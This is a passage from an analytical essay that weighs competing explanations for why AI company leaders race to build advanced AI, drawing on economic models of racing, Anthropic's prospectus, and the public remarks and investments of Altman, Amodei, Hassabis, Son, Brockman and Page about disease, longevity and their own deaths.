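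A critic who suspects leaders of racing to save their own lives has a good answer, which is that Marsh may think a rival's victory would kill her. If she believes it would carry an extra chance of about 12% that she dies, on top of the risks in the table, losing is worth less than 0.79 to her and she should rush again. Smith's account suggests that people at the leading companies distrust their rivals at least that much. Hope and rivalry would then both drive Marsh, who wants to live and doesn't trust the other company to let her. But the evidence for this would have to include her opinion of her competitors as well as her hope for a cure.

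Some economists apply the same logic to countries. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that measures the rivalry between them. By this definition, a country that pauses alone must lose security. But the formula contains no term for a disaster that would hit both countries, so this conclusion is close to an assumption.

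### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how competition affects the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule limiting how much computing power each company could use to make models stronger, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. One company's restraint achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. This supports the leaders' claim that pausing alone is futile.

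Gan asks why the companies refuse to wait one more month when, at racing speed, a month's wait would cut the accumulated danger by 8.3% on his scale. Part of the explanation is ordinary impatience, which he sets at 0.25% a month, and part is that each company counts only its own share of the harm. Together, these would make a company refuse a month's wait only if it cut the danger by 0.75% or less. He attributes the rest of the companies' refusal to the contest for commercial leadership.

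However, Gan chose the strength of the contest so that his companies would race at the speed he had assumed. Survival hope, or anything else that makes leaders hurry, could produce the same speed. Although Gan doesn't do so, his formula can be used to calculate how strong that hope would have to be, because a leader's chance of dying before the prize arrives has the same effect as impatience. To replace the contest entirely, that chance would have to be about 26% a year, roughly a hundred times the figure for a healthy 40-year-old. If the danger at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the chance of dying would have to be about 4% a year, which is typical of people aged around 80. If the danger were below about 12%, ordinary impatience would be enough without any contest. So if leaders believe the larger risks they quote, fear of dying before the cure arrives explains their speed much less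 well than rivalry does. If they privately think the risk is small, ordinary impatience may be enough to explain it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that rivalry doesn't always lead to a race. In their model, two firms that care only about profit can change speed at any moment. A disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium they find. When it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm in front does better to stop and wait. In between, either pattern can last. So an executive who says the danger is very high can't assume that competition leaves him no choice. In the middle range, the outcome may depend on what each leader expects of the other, which leaves more room for personal motives than people who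 blame competition usually admit.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because the teams in that paper choose their precautions once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. AI companies keep making new decisions, so the later model is probably the better guide on this point.

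*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a little evidence about how people behave in such races. It analyses the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and earned more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that players would make fewer unsafe moves when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' measured attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind seemed more willing to take risks.

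This only loosely fits the view that rivals matter more than temperament. The effect of falling behind was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show what the players would have done without a rival. The players also faced the danger from their own risks, whereas an AI developer exposes everybody else.

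### Investors and revenue

Aguirre describes the commercial prize as a large share of the world's yearly output of about $100 trillion, which companies could capture by replacing human labour. Quartz reported that in January 2026 Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap".

The most detailed public accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before a planned share sale. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It spent $1.60 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and 48 cents in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). The ratio improved because revenue grew fast, and Anthropic has made promises that depend on further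 growth.

Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its pace in early 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Many of these costs are fixed, while most customers pay for what they use. Anthropic acknowledges that if growth disappoints, it could run short of cash and default on some of its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so it can't expect to keep its customers if it stops releasing models for a year.

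Investors add to the pressure. In May 2026 they put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. That was about 20 times its annual revenue at the time, which makes sense only if the company keeps growing quickly. When quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%, talk of a $2 trillion valuation was replaced by expectations of about $1.5 trillion. A hypothetical executive with 1% of the shares would have lost $5 billion on paper. Such sums could influence a leader who never thinks about ageing, and Brockman's diary shows that at least one founder thought about his own fortune.

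Some investors also sell computing power to the companies they invest in. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and supply it, so when it expands they profit from both their sales and their shares. Microsoft has a similar position at OpenAI. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified.

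Still, Anthropic is not desperate for money. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that it has $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. Its largest monthly bill may be the $3.1 billion it will owe SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, once all the promised capacity is running. Its cash would cover that bill alone for about three and a half years. The founders also largely keep control through a special class of shares, so outside investors can't easily replace them for being too careful. Money gives the founders a strong reason to hurry, but they could resist it for a while, and whether they do depends partly on what they want.

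Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Companies list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this shows that Anthropic recognises the trade-off but not how large it is. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve itself. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety because investors are reading. If he is right, the prospectus makes Anthropic look more commercial than it is.

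### Who started the race

The main objection to this view is that, although competition explains why nobody stops, it doesn't explain why these people started. When Hassabis and his co-founders set up DeepMind in 2010, no rival was close to AGI and there was hardly any revenue to be made. Like them, the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose to build AGI when they could have done something else, so none of these founders can blame competition for everything they have done since.

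People who stress competition can reply that most of these founders already had rivals to fear. OpenAI's founders worried about Google in their private emails. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk started xAI when OpenAI and Anthropic were well established. On this account, only the earliest entrants need a different explanation, and even they may have expected competitors to appear.

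The reply explains the founders' motives better than it justifies the results. Each founder who entered to keep AI out of worse hands also added another competitor. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams usually increase the danger, and in Gan's model each company races harder when there are more companies. A new company makes the world safer only if its better conduct, or its influence on the others, outweighs the danger added by more competition.

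The objection also matters less for risk decisions than for the founding of companies. Hassabis might have started DeepMind out of curiosity or a wish to cure disease, and Google might have rushed out a product years later because OpenAI had released one. But most of the founders still run their companies, and their original motives may still affect how much they would mind losing to a competitor.

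Amodei and Sutskever left a leading developer and started new companies from scratch, although someone who wanted only a cure could have stayed where progress was fastest. They evidently cared about who would build superintelligence, and how. Distrust, ambition or a different idea of safety explains this more easily than the hope of living longer does on its own, unless they thought the company they were leaving would get them killed.

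## Views that point to legacy, curiosity, concern for others or persuasion

### Legacy

Haggstrom thinks Amodei's wish to press ahead is driven "probably more so by glory and ambition than by strictly commercial incentives", and he does not suggest that Amodei is trying to live longer. His evidence is the last paragraph of Amodei's essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei writes that the coming years will be impossibly hard, that he has seen enough courage and nobility to believe "we can win", and that there is no time to lose. Haggstrom thinks this sounds like a man who sees himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future, and that such a man might launch superintelligence without asking for anyone's consent.

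One paragraph is weak evidence for a judgement about character. Most of the essay is about what could go wrong, so Amodei may have meant that there is no time to lose in dealing with it. Haggstrom cites no private letter or conversation, and he finds Amodei's policy abhorrent, which may incline him to read Amodei unflatteringly.

Masayoshi Son, who founded and runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's largest investors, has described a legacy motive. On 21 June 2024 he told shareholders that everything SoftBank had done so far was a warm-up for his great dream of artificial superintelligence (ASI), according to Reuters' *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024). "I think I was born to realize ASI," he said. He also recalled weeping two years earlier because he was getting old, had limited time left and hadn't "done anything yet". Daniel (2024),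 in *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial*, reports both remarks. Quartz words the first slightly differently, with the same meaning.

Son treats his death as a deadline. He cried because he had achieved too little, and he did not say that he hoped AI would give him more time. His list of problems that superintelligence could help with included disease alongside wars and a meteor strike.

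In June 2026, Son, then 68, said that he would lead SoftBank for another 10 or 15 years, although he had earlier planned to hand over before he turned 70. He hopes to achieve superintelligence in his seventies and wants SoftBank to be "the world's best", according to Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade*. He has also told shareholders that he wants it to become the number one platform for superintelligence, with a position like Google's or Microsoft's, as DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank aims to become 'artificial super intelligence' platform leader* reports. These plans suggest that he wants more than a cure, since a younger successor could pursue that.

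But Son also keeps his power by staying on, and he cares a lot about money. At the 2026 meeting he set a target of multiplying SoftBank's net asset value (its holdings minus its debts) by 14 within 16 years. In his 2024 message to investors, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, he called maximising that value the group's "primary objective" and said he checked it every day. He affects risk decisions mostly by supplying capital, since OpenAI's own leaders decide when to release its models. His remarks show that a legacy motive exists near the top of the industry, but not that it made any model less safe.

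A leader who wants the credit cares who succeeds first, even if the cure would reach her either way. But she may also mind losing because she wants money or distrusts her rivals, so a better test would remove both reasons. Suppose a competitor that Marsh trusts completely is about to succeed and offers her a generous price for her company. If she wants to live longer, she should sell, because the treatment may come sooner. She should also sell if she wants money, or if her only worry was that a careless company might win. If she refuses, she probably wants the achievement for herself, or the power that comes with it.

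The wish to be first can also explain much greater haste than survival hope can. In the earlier example, Marsh stood to gain from three months of safety tests even if they cut a 25% risk of catastrophe by only 0.15 percentage points. Now suppose that she cares only about being first, and that a rival has a 10% chance of beating her during those three months. Waiting is better for her only if

0.9 × (1 − new risk) > 0.75,

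so the tests would have to bring the risk below about 16.7%, a cut of more than 8 points. If a rival's success were worth half as much to her as her own, and the rival's AI carried a 25% risk, the tests would still have to cut her risk by about 4 points. A chief executive who overrules her safety team to save three months is therefore behaving much more like someone who wants to win than like someone who wants to reach 150.

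A legacy motive can also make a leader careful. No one will be left to remember her if humanity dies out, and a disaster ten years after her death would ruin her name, although it would not matter to someone who cared only about her own lifespan. If an old or sick leader has given up on a cure but still spends heavily on safety work that will produce benefits after her death, she may well be thinking of her reputation. She may also simply care about the people who will outlive her.

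### Curiosity

Hinton spent decades on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI, before anyone could plausibly promise that they would cure ageing. Taylor recalls in *T for Transformer* that when somebody asked Hinton about the social consequences of his work, he answered that he would have done it whatever it led to, because the joy of discovery was too sweet. Hinton also used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American atomic bomb project, saying that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it.

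Taylor took Hinton's answer as a mild rebuke to the questioner, meaning that society should not rely on individuals with ordinary human weaknesses to protect it. If so, Hinton was partly making a point about regulation. But he evidently did not work on AI to live for ever. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying, "So we've got immortality, but it's not for us," meaning that machines could have it and people could not. His career shows that a person can do a great deal to advance a dangerous technology without hoping it will help them survive.

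Hinton thinks curiosity drives most researchers. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that they want to know how to make a computer recognise things in images or generate a convincing video, and don't begin by asking what will become of humanity. He says the companies' owners want short-term profits. If he is right, curiosity explains why the technology exists, while money explains when companies release it. But this division is too simple for some of the most influential people. Hassabis, Amodei and Sutskever were all researchers before they ran companies, and they may still be as curious as any of their staff.

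The executives in Harris's second-hand account want to meet the most intelligent being they have ever encountered, which is a grander object of curiosity than image recognition. *AI Expert*, an online summary of the interview, adds that they feel they will somehow be part of it. That feeling could be close to a legacy motive, or even to a hope of surviving in some other form, but we can't tell which from a third-hand paraphrase.

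A leader driven by curiosity would move fast but have no special interest in medicine, and would fund biology only when its problems were interesting. Once the system was finished, she could study it in the laboratory for years without wanting to release it, whereas a leader who hoped for a longer life would eventually need to get treatments out of it. She would resent a rule against building the system much more than a rule against selling it. If she rushed the product to market anyway, she must have had another motive, most obviously money.

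Age does not separate the two motives well, because a curious person also wants to see what she is curious about before she dies. Loss of hope would separate them, because if Marsh gave up on a cure, she would still be just as curious and would carry on as fast as before.

Hinton's conduct changed when his beliefs about the danger did. By 2023 he had stopped repeating the Oppenheimer line, and he left Google, at 75, to speak freely about the risks. So alarm can outweigh curiosity. However, he was at an age when most people have retired and had no company of his own to lose, so a 45-year-old founder would find it much harder to do the same.

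### Concern for people now alive

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI down causes deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is a form of murder. People who make this argument usually cite Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Developers tend to make the case for speed more gently. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade, and he has linked some of his urgency to his father's death.

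A day's delay would lead to 170,000 deaths only if AI could prevent every death worldwide from the day it arrived. If its treatments prevented half of all deaths and reached half the world, the figure would be about 42,500. It would be lower still if clinical trials, factories and hospitals delayed treatments for longer than AI research did, because pausing AI training might then add little to patients' wait.

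The argument is also hard to combine with the claim that rivals make restraint pointless. If another company will build the same system next month anyway, a leader who pauses alone hardly delays the cure, so her pause would not cause thousands of deaths a day. A pause would lead to many deaths only if the whole industry stopped, and then she would have no rival to fear. A leader who uses both arguments can object to every kind of pause. She may sincerely believe both, but she should not add them together, because they apply to different kinds of pause.

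Deaths from a catastrophe count too. At a 25% risk of catastrophe, a year's delay would be justified for the sake of people now alive if it cut the risk by at least 0.57 percentage points, or about 0.0016 points a day. Someone who counts daily deaths therefore has a reason to hurry only if she thinks another day of safety work would cut the risk by less than that.

We can't judge from this arithmetic whether leaders mean what they say, because a person can be moved by a bad argument. If concern for others moves them, we should expect them to work on medical uses and make the results widely available, and such conduct deserves more weight than a speech. DeepMind's AlphaFold is the obvious example. It predicts a protein's shape from its chemical formula, which helps biologists work out what the protein does. Taylor calls the open sharing of its results an extraordinary gift to humanity.

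AlphaFold does not clearly show whether the motive was concern for others or hope of a longer life, because someone who wanted a cure for himself would also want biologists everywhere to have good tools. It also fits curiosity, since it addressed a beautiful scientific problem, and a desire for legacy, since it won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. AlphaFold exposed the public to very little danger. The decisions that might have endangered the public came under more commercial pressure. When ChatGPT threatened Google's search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, and Hassabis gave up some of his independence in return for leading the combined unit. Afterwards, Taylor found it hard to be optimistic about AI research aimed at anything except advertising revenue.

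A choice between diseases would reveal more. Malaria kills mostly young children in poor countries, and a chief executive in California does not need a cure for it. If Marsh wanted to save as many people as possible, she would use her best systems on diseases like malaria as well as on ageing, and she would worry about whether poor patients could afford the treatments. If she were thinking of herself, she would concentrate on ageing and leave the price to others. She would also have less reason to care about a treatment that arrived after her death, whereas someone thinking of humanity would value it just as much as one that arrived before.

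### Persuasion

Some people suspect that leaders talk about cures to make rapid AI development acceptable. Bartlett suggested this in his interview with Harris (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said that people he has trusted for years have met the head of one of the biggest AI companies, and they tell him that the man describes a frightening future in private. When Bartlett watches the same man on a podcast, he hears mostly about abundance and curing cancer. Bartlett said a billionaire friend had also told him that some people who run these companies privately put the chance of disaster well above 5% but feel trapped in a race.

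Bartlett describes a leader who hides his fear, but such a leader may still believe in the cures. A person can think both that AI will end cancer and that it may kill everyone. Some leaders also don't hide their fear. Amodei has given his 25% estimate in front of an audience, and even Haggstrom praises him for speaking so openly about the risks. Bartlett may be right about the man his friends met, but his story doesn't describe Amodei well.

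If AI leaders talk about cures only to persuade people, cures should be prominent in their speeches and absent from their private records. Prominence in speeches is almost useless as a test, because sincere people also use their best argument in public. A surgeon raising money for her hospital talks about the children it saves, not her salary or how much she enjoys operating, and nobody concludes that she is indifferent to the children. Similarly, a leader who cares about disease would give much the same speech as one who has only noticed that audiences care about it.

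Private records can distinguish these leaders only if they show founders explaining to each other why they want to build AI. Most executive emails are about hiring, chips and money, so it means little if they don't mention cancer. But if founders discuss their motives at length and mention control, fame and wealth but never medicine, the suspicion that they talk about cures to persuade the public becomes much stronger. It becomes weaker if they also talk about cures when they expect no outsider to read it. The next question is whose cure they mean, because a leader who hopes to extend his own life might speak of everyone's health in public and of his own in private.

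Interviews are also a bad guide to leaders' values because speakers often leave their value judgements unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. They sorted the premises into types, such as facts, forecasts and value judgements, and filled in the unstated ones by assuming that each speaker was coherent, though not necessarily honest. Guests left about 42% of their value judgements unstated, the highest share for any type of premise, against 9% of their claims about present facts. A willingness to trade other people's safety for a longer life would be a value judgement.

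Koçak and colleagues suggest that podcast guests may have left out their values because they thought them obvious. They compare Yann LeCun, an optimist who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. The researchers warn that what people say may not match their private reasoning, so the agreement may only reflect what guests are willing to say on a podcast.

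Leaders can also persuade themselves of their stated motives. Haggstrom worries that Amodei will read Bostrom's paper and find in it another reason for what he already wants to do. If that happened, Amodei would write about cures in his diary as well as in his speeches, and sincerely believe it, even though ambition had come first. Timing might still reveal this. A leader who wrote about curing disease before he founded a company has a better claim to that motive than one who began after critics asked why he was in such a hurry.

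### When one person has several motives

All four explanations can be true of the same person, who may also hope to live longer. In 2024 alone, Son spoke of his destiny, the progress of humanity and the value of SoftBank's shares, and he could have been sincere about all three. Another leader might have entered the field out of curiosity and stayed because he wanted to be first. He might also have a sick parent and want to see his own grandchildren grow old, yet talk about cancer when he testifies to a legislature because it is the most persuasive of his true reasons.

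The wish to live longer can also be a reason to slow AI development. Haggstrom, who is 58, wants to slow it because he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

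## What AI leaders have said and done about their own deaths

When a leader talks about ending ageing, headlines often don't make clear whether he means his own life or everyone's, so his exact words matter. The date matters too, because a remark from 2016 is weak evidence about a decision in 2025 if the speaker has since changed his mind.

### Sam Altman

Altman has talked more about his own death than the other leaders discussed here, and his views seem to have changed.

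In a 2016 profile in The New Yorker, within a year of OpenAI's founding, Sam Altman said that the best future was one in which people merged with AI. In what he called the "full-on-crazy version", people would upload their brains into the cloud. "I'd love that," he said, according to *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, an essay in Truthdig by the philosopher Émile Torres. Altman was talking about outliving his own body. None of the other leaders' remarks comes as close to expressing a hope of surviving death.

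Altman repeated the idea in 2018, when he was 32. He was one of 25 people who had put down $10,000 each to join the waiting list of a startup called Nectome, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”*. Nectome planned to pump embalming chemicals into the arteries of terminally ill customers while they were alive and under anaesthetic. This would kill them, but it might preserve their brains well enough for scientists to scan them one day and recreate the person in a computer. "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud," Altman told the magazine. He was fairly sure that minds would be digitised in his lifetime. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who favours the method, suggested that it might take 100 years to map the connections in a brain.

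Altman's deposit is weaker evidence than his prediction about his own brain. Nectome would refund the deposit to anyone who changed their mind, and $10,000 was a small sum for him. He also ran Y Combinator, the startup programme that had put $120,000 into Nectome, so his name on the list helped to advertise a company he was backing. The prediction was an odd thing to say to a reporter and had no obvious benefit to OpenAI. It also shows that he believed the technology would arrive in time for him, which any explanation based on hope of survival requires.

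If Altman trusted Nectome, though, he had less reason to hurry, as advocates of brain preservation point out.

#### Retro Biosciences

Altman's largest personal investment in longevity was in Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that he had supplied all of its first $180 million, among the largest sums any individual had put into a longevity startup. He had also put $375 million into Helion, a nuclear fusion company. *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him as saying that the two investments together took "all my liquid net worth". In January 2025 Retro was trying to raise another $1 billion, partly from Altman, according to Fortune (2025).

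Sam Altman put a third of his ready money into slowing ageing, so he evidently takes the subject seriously. But he put twice as much into fusion, and his longevity money bought shares, which may make him richer. When the journalist Kara Swisher interviewed him about longevity for CNN in *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035* (2026), he pointed out that everybody gets old, so a treatment would have a mass market. Rich men who don't run AI companies also fund longevity work. Prakash mentions Peter Thiel, who gave millions to a longevity foundation in 2006, and Jeff Bezos, who reportedly backed the $3 billion startup Altos Labs. Altman's stake is unusually large for an individual, but interest in longevity is common among people with his kind of wealth.

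Swisher asked whether he had become interested because he wanted to live longer or because he liked science fiction. "I think kind of all of the above," he said, adding that keeping people younger for longer might deal with many health problems at once. He therefore admitted to some personal motive for funding Retro, but did not say he had the same motive for building AI.

He has also experimented on himself. He reportedly takes metformin, a diabetes drug that some people believe slows ageing. He told Swisher that years ago, when the appetite suppressants called GLP-1s were new, he got some from a pharmacy that mixed its own and accidentally injected a huge overdose. His pulse rose to about 150, and he spent several days in a hospital bed. Swisher had asked whether he ever fell for longevity fads, but he didn't say what he had hoped the drug would do. At most, the story suggests that he is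 willing to risk his own health, which is different from risking other people's.

#### The change in 2025

In October 2025 Mathias Döpfner, who runs the publisher Axel Springer, asked Altman about eternal life. Altman replied that forever seemed a long time, and that progress "requires death and turnover and new people", according to Windows Central's *Forever seems like a long time*. He wouldn't name an age he hoped to reach, but said he wanted a long, healthy life and then a short decline.

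Altman told Swisher much the same. He was now very sceptical about uploading his brain and worried that somebody might mistreat him in a simulation forever. "I like my body," he said. He hoped to die quickly and painlessly, perhaps of a heart attack in his sleep when he was very old. He had recently turned 40, traditionally about the halfway point, and felt all right about it, though he assumed he would live "much longer than 80 if things go well". CNN posted the interview in May 2026, but Altman says in it that ChatGPT is about three years old, so he probably spoke in late 2025. He therefore gave the same practised answer in both interviews during the same period, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

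He may have changed his mind in his thirties. He may also have learned that his old answer sounded bad. Swisher described the Silicon Valley wish to live for ever as narcissistic and vaguely selfish just before she asked whether he shared it, which gave him, as a famous chief executive, a reason to play it down. He had much less to lose in 2018, because few people outside the technology business knew who he was, so his earlier remarks deserve somewhat more weight as a guide to what he wanted then. But if he had been determined to hide the wish, he probably would not have told her that he expected to live well past 80.

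Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022, after he had talked about uploading and before he disowned it. Those years matter for judging OpenAI's decisions, but the only evidence of his views from that time is his investment in Retro, which has a far more modest aim than uploading. He told Swisher that Retro's treatments might not lengthen life and might only keep people healthy for more of it.

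Even a modest hope could affect a selfish calculation, depending on how much danger he sees. Suppose that he has 40 years left and expects AI to add ten. In Bostrom's simple bet, he should accept any risk below 1 − 40/50, or 20%, if the only alternative is never to build the technology. If he can wait, the answer depends on his estimate of the risk. At 25%, as in the earlier example, a healthy 40-year-old gains by waiting a year even if safety work removes only a hundredth of the danger. At 2%, the figure that Altman once gave for extinction, waiting is better for him only if

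0.9975 × (1 − new risk) > 0.98,

so a year's work would have to bring the risk down to about 1.75%, removing an eighth of it. Survival hope is therefore a more plausible reason for haste in a leader who thinks that the danger is small. But such a leader hardly needs a special reason to press on.

#### Torres's reading

Torres argues that Altman wants digital minds to replace humanity and is preparing to become one himself. Torres relies largely on the 2016 and 2018 remarks, a 2017 blog post by Altman called "The Merge", and what Altman told Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz for a 2026 New Yorker profile.

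Altman's remarks about uploading show that he once wanted this for himself, but what he said isn't enough to support the wider claim. In "The Merge" he wrote that merging could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Torres says befriending a chatbot isn't a true merger. That is a fair criticism of Altman's definition, but it doesn't show that Altman secretly had a narrower one. Altman also said that without a merger, either we would enslave AI or it would enslave us, and by "we" he meant humanity as a whole. Torres takes this as a prediction that AI and the people who merge with it will enslave everyone who refuses, but Altman didn't say that in the quoted passage.

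Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he would count it as winning if people "crazy uplevel" and "the insane sci-fi future comes true for all of us". Torres takes this to mean that everyone should become software, but it could just as easily mean that everyone should become cleverer, richer or healthier. In the essay, Torres also treats the Nectome deposit as a current plan and leaves out the October 2025 interview in which Altman defended death.

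In a discussion on Hacker News, someone who appears to have co-written the profile said, after many hours of conversation with Altman, that winning was something like his true north star. Some people in the profile describe a desire for power, as distinct from wealth. The writer thought Altman probably also believes, to some extent, that his gaining power would lead to abundance for everybody. This is a reporter's cautious impression, but the reporter had asked Altman about his motives directly and at length. The impression fits a legacy motive or a love of power better than a fear of death.

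### Greg Brockman

Brockman spoke about death at a Wall Street Journal technology event in November 2026. Pplware's *E se a morte passasse a ser uma escolha?* reproduces the fullest English wording of his remarks. He said that "we all suffer", mentioned "the question of even just thinking about death becoming a choice", and added that all of this was possible. He expected AI to make real strides in curing diseases within 12 to 18 months, or by May 2028 at the latest, but said the full effects would take time.

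Brockman was speaking of people in general and didn't mention his own plans. He gave a date for progress against disease but none for making death optional. A leader who hoped to escape death might well talk like this, but so might any executive whose company sells AI to biologists. Pplware notes that OpenAI's president is likely to present its technology as something that could let us live forever. Brockman admitted that promises of cures had become a trope in his field.

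Brockman's favourite example is about a dog with cancer. According to Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?*, he has told the story of a man who treated his pet with a personalised drug developed with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT helped the owner find the right people, machines and techniques, though it did not make the drug or cure the dog, and the dog lived longer. The story is a good one to tell customers, but it contains no hint that Brockman worries about his own lifespan. His private diary is a better place to look for his motives.

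### Dario Amodei

Amodei's father, Riccardo, died of a rare illness in 2006. Amodei, then in his early twenties, switched his graduate work at Princeton from theoretical physics to biology. Four years after Riccardo's death, a new treatment made the illness 95% curable, according to 1440's *The life of Anthropic's CEO*.

The journalist Alex Kantrowitz made this loss central to his 2025 profile of Amodei in Big Technology. He conducted more than two dozen interviews with Amodei and his friends, colleagues and competitors to learn what drove Amodei and why he expected powerful AI so soon. He titled the section on Amodei's early life "A Curable Illness".

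Amodei's switch to biology is the best evidence that any of these leaders cared about disease before he had something to sell. He made the switch some 15 years before he founded Anthropic, and he gave up his place in a field he loved. Much later, when Anthropic was already famous, people told Kantrowitz that grief had prompted the change, and they may have simplified the story in retelling it. But the career change is documented, and it fits their explanation well.

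Amodei's story is also hard to read as hope for his own survival, since a man in his early twenties has about 60 years ahead of him and little selfish reason to hurry medicine along. The story is about a patient who missed a cure by four years, and it most naturally suggests that delay kills particular people. But Fortune reported that his father's death drives both his pursuit of beneficial AI and his warnings about its dangers. Because the experience can support either haste or caution, we can't use it to predict which Amodei will choose when he has to decide about a model.

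In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei suggests that AI could double the human lifespan to about 150, since life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century. After that, people might reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. Most people alive today could then live as long as they wanted, though he warns that biology may not allow it. In an August 2026 post, he predicted that AI could cure most disease in five to ten years.

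Amodei was born in 1983, so on these forecasts he would be in his forties or early fifties when the cures arrived. He therefore believes that AI could lengthen life soon enough to help him, which is what survival hope requires. Yet the essay makes its case for everyone now living and doesn't dwell on his own prospects. If his own survival were much on his mind, one might expect him to mention it, since he writes at length, often returns to the future of medicine, and is frank about a painful family matter. The omission is fair, though not strong, evidence that he thinks about other people's deaths more than his own.

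### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis told the CBS programme 60 Minutes in 2025 that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. He started Isomorphic Labs, which applies AI to drug discovery, and opened AlphaFold to biologists everywhere. These remarks and acts concern patients in general rather than his own death. Isomorphic is also meant to make money, and he plainly enjoys the science.

Hassabis and Amodei may not be promising the same thing. When Hassabis says that AlphaFold will one day cure cancer, Slow Boring takes him to mean that specialised tools will speed up protein prediction and drug discovery, and so gradually lead to better treatments. Amodei relies on AI that trains better AI until it can solve everything. A system that improves itself might escape human control, which a tool that predicts proteins can't do. A leader who wanted to live longer and thought specialised tools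 would be enough would therefore have no medical reason to build anything more dangerous.

Google DeepMind builds both specialised tools and general models. A hope for cures doesn't explain why it competes to build the strongest general model, unless Hassabis thinks that specialised tools will be too slow. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who took part in the debate that Slow Boring describes, doubts that today's language models will speed up cures much. She expects people to go on curing cancer at about the rate of the past 40 years, because these models do best at tasks where someone can check the answer, which isn't possible for many tasks in cancer biology. Her doubts are relevant to the leaders' motives only if the leaders share them, and they evidently don't.

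### Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Mark Zuckerberg

In 2013 Page funded Calico, a Google division that studies ageing, beginning what National Geographic calls a hunt for the new fountain of youth. Time magazine, not Page, asked on its cover whether Google could solve death. Page told the magazine that curing cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy. That is an argument for studying ageing as a whole, and it is about average life expectancy rather than his own.

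Page paid for Calico with his company's money, whereas Altman paid for Retro with his own. Calico is therefore weaker evidence of a personal wish for a longer life, although Page may have had one. Google bought DeepMind only a few months after it founded Calico, so Page was investing in longevity and AGI at the same time. But Google had the cash to fund many projects under Page, including self-driving cars and internet balloons. Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so any hope he had of a longer life could have affected its later release decisions only indirectly.

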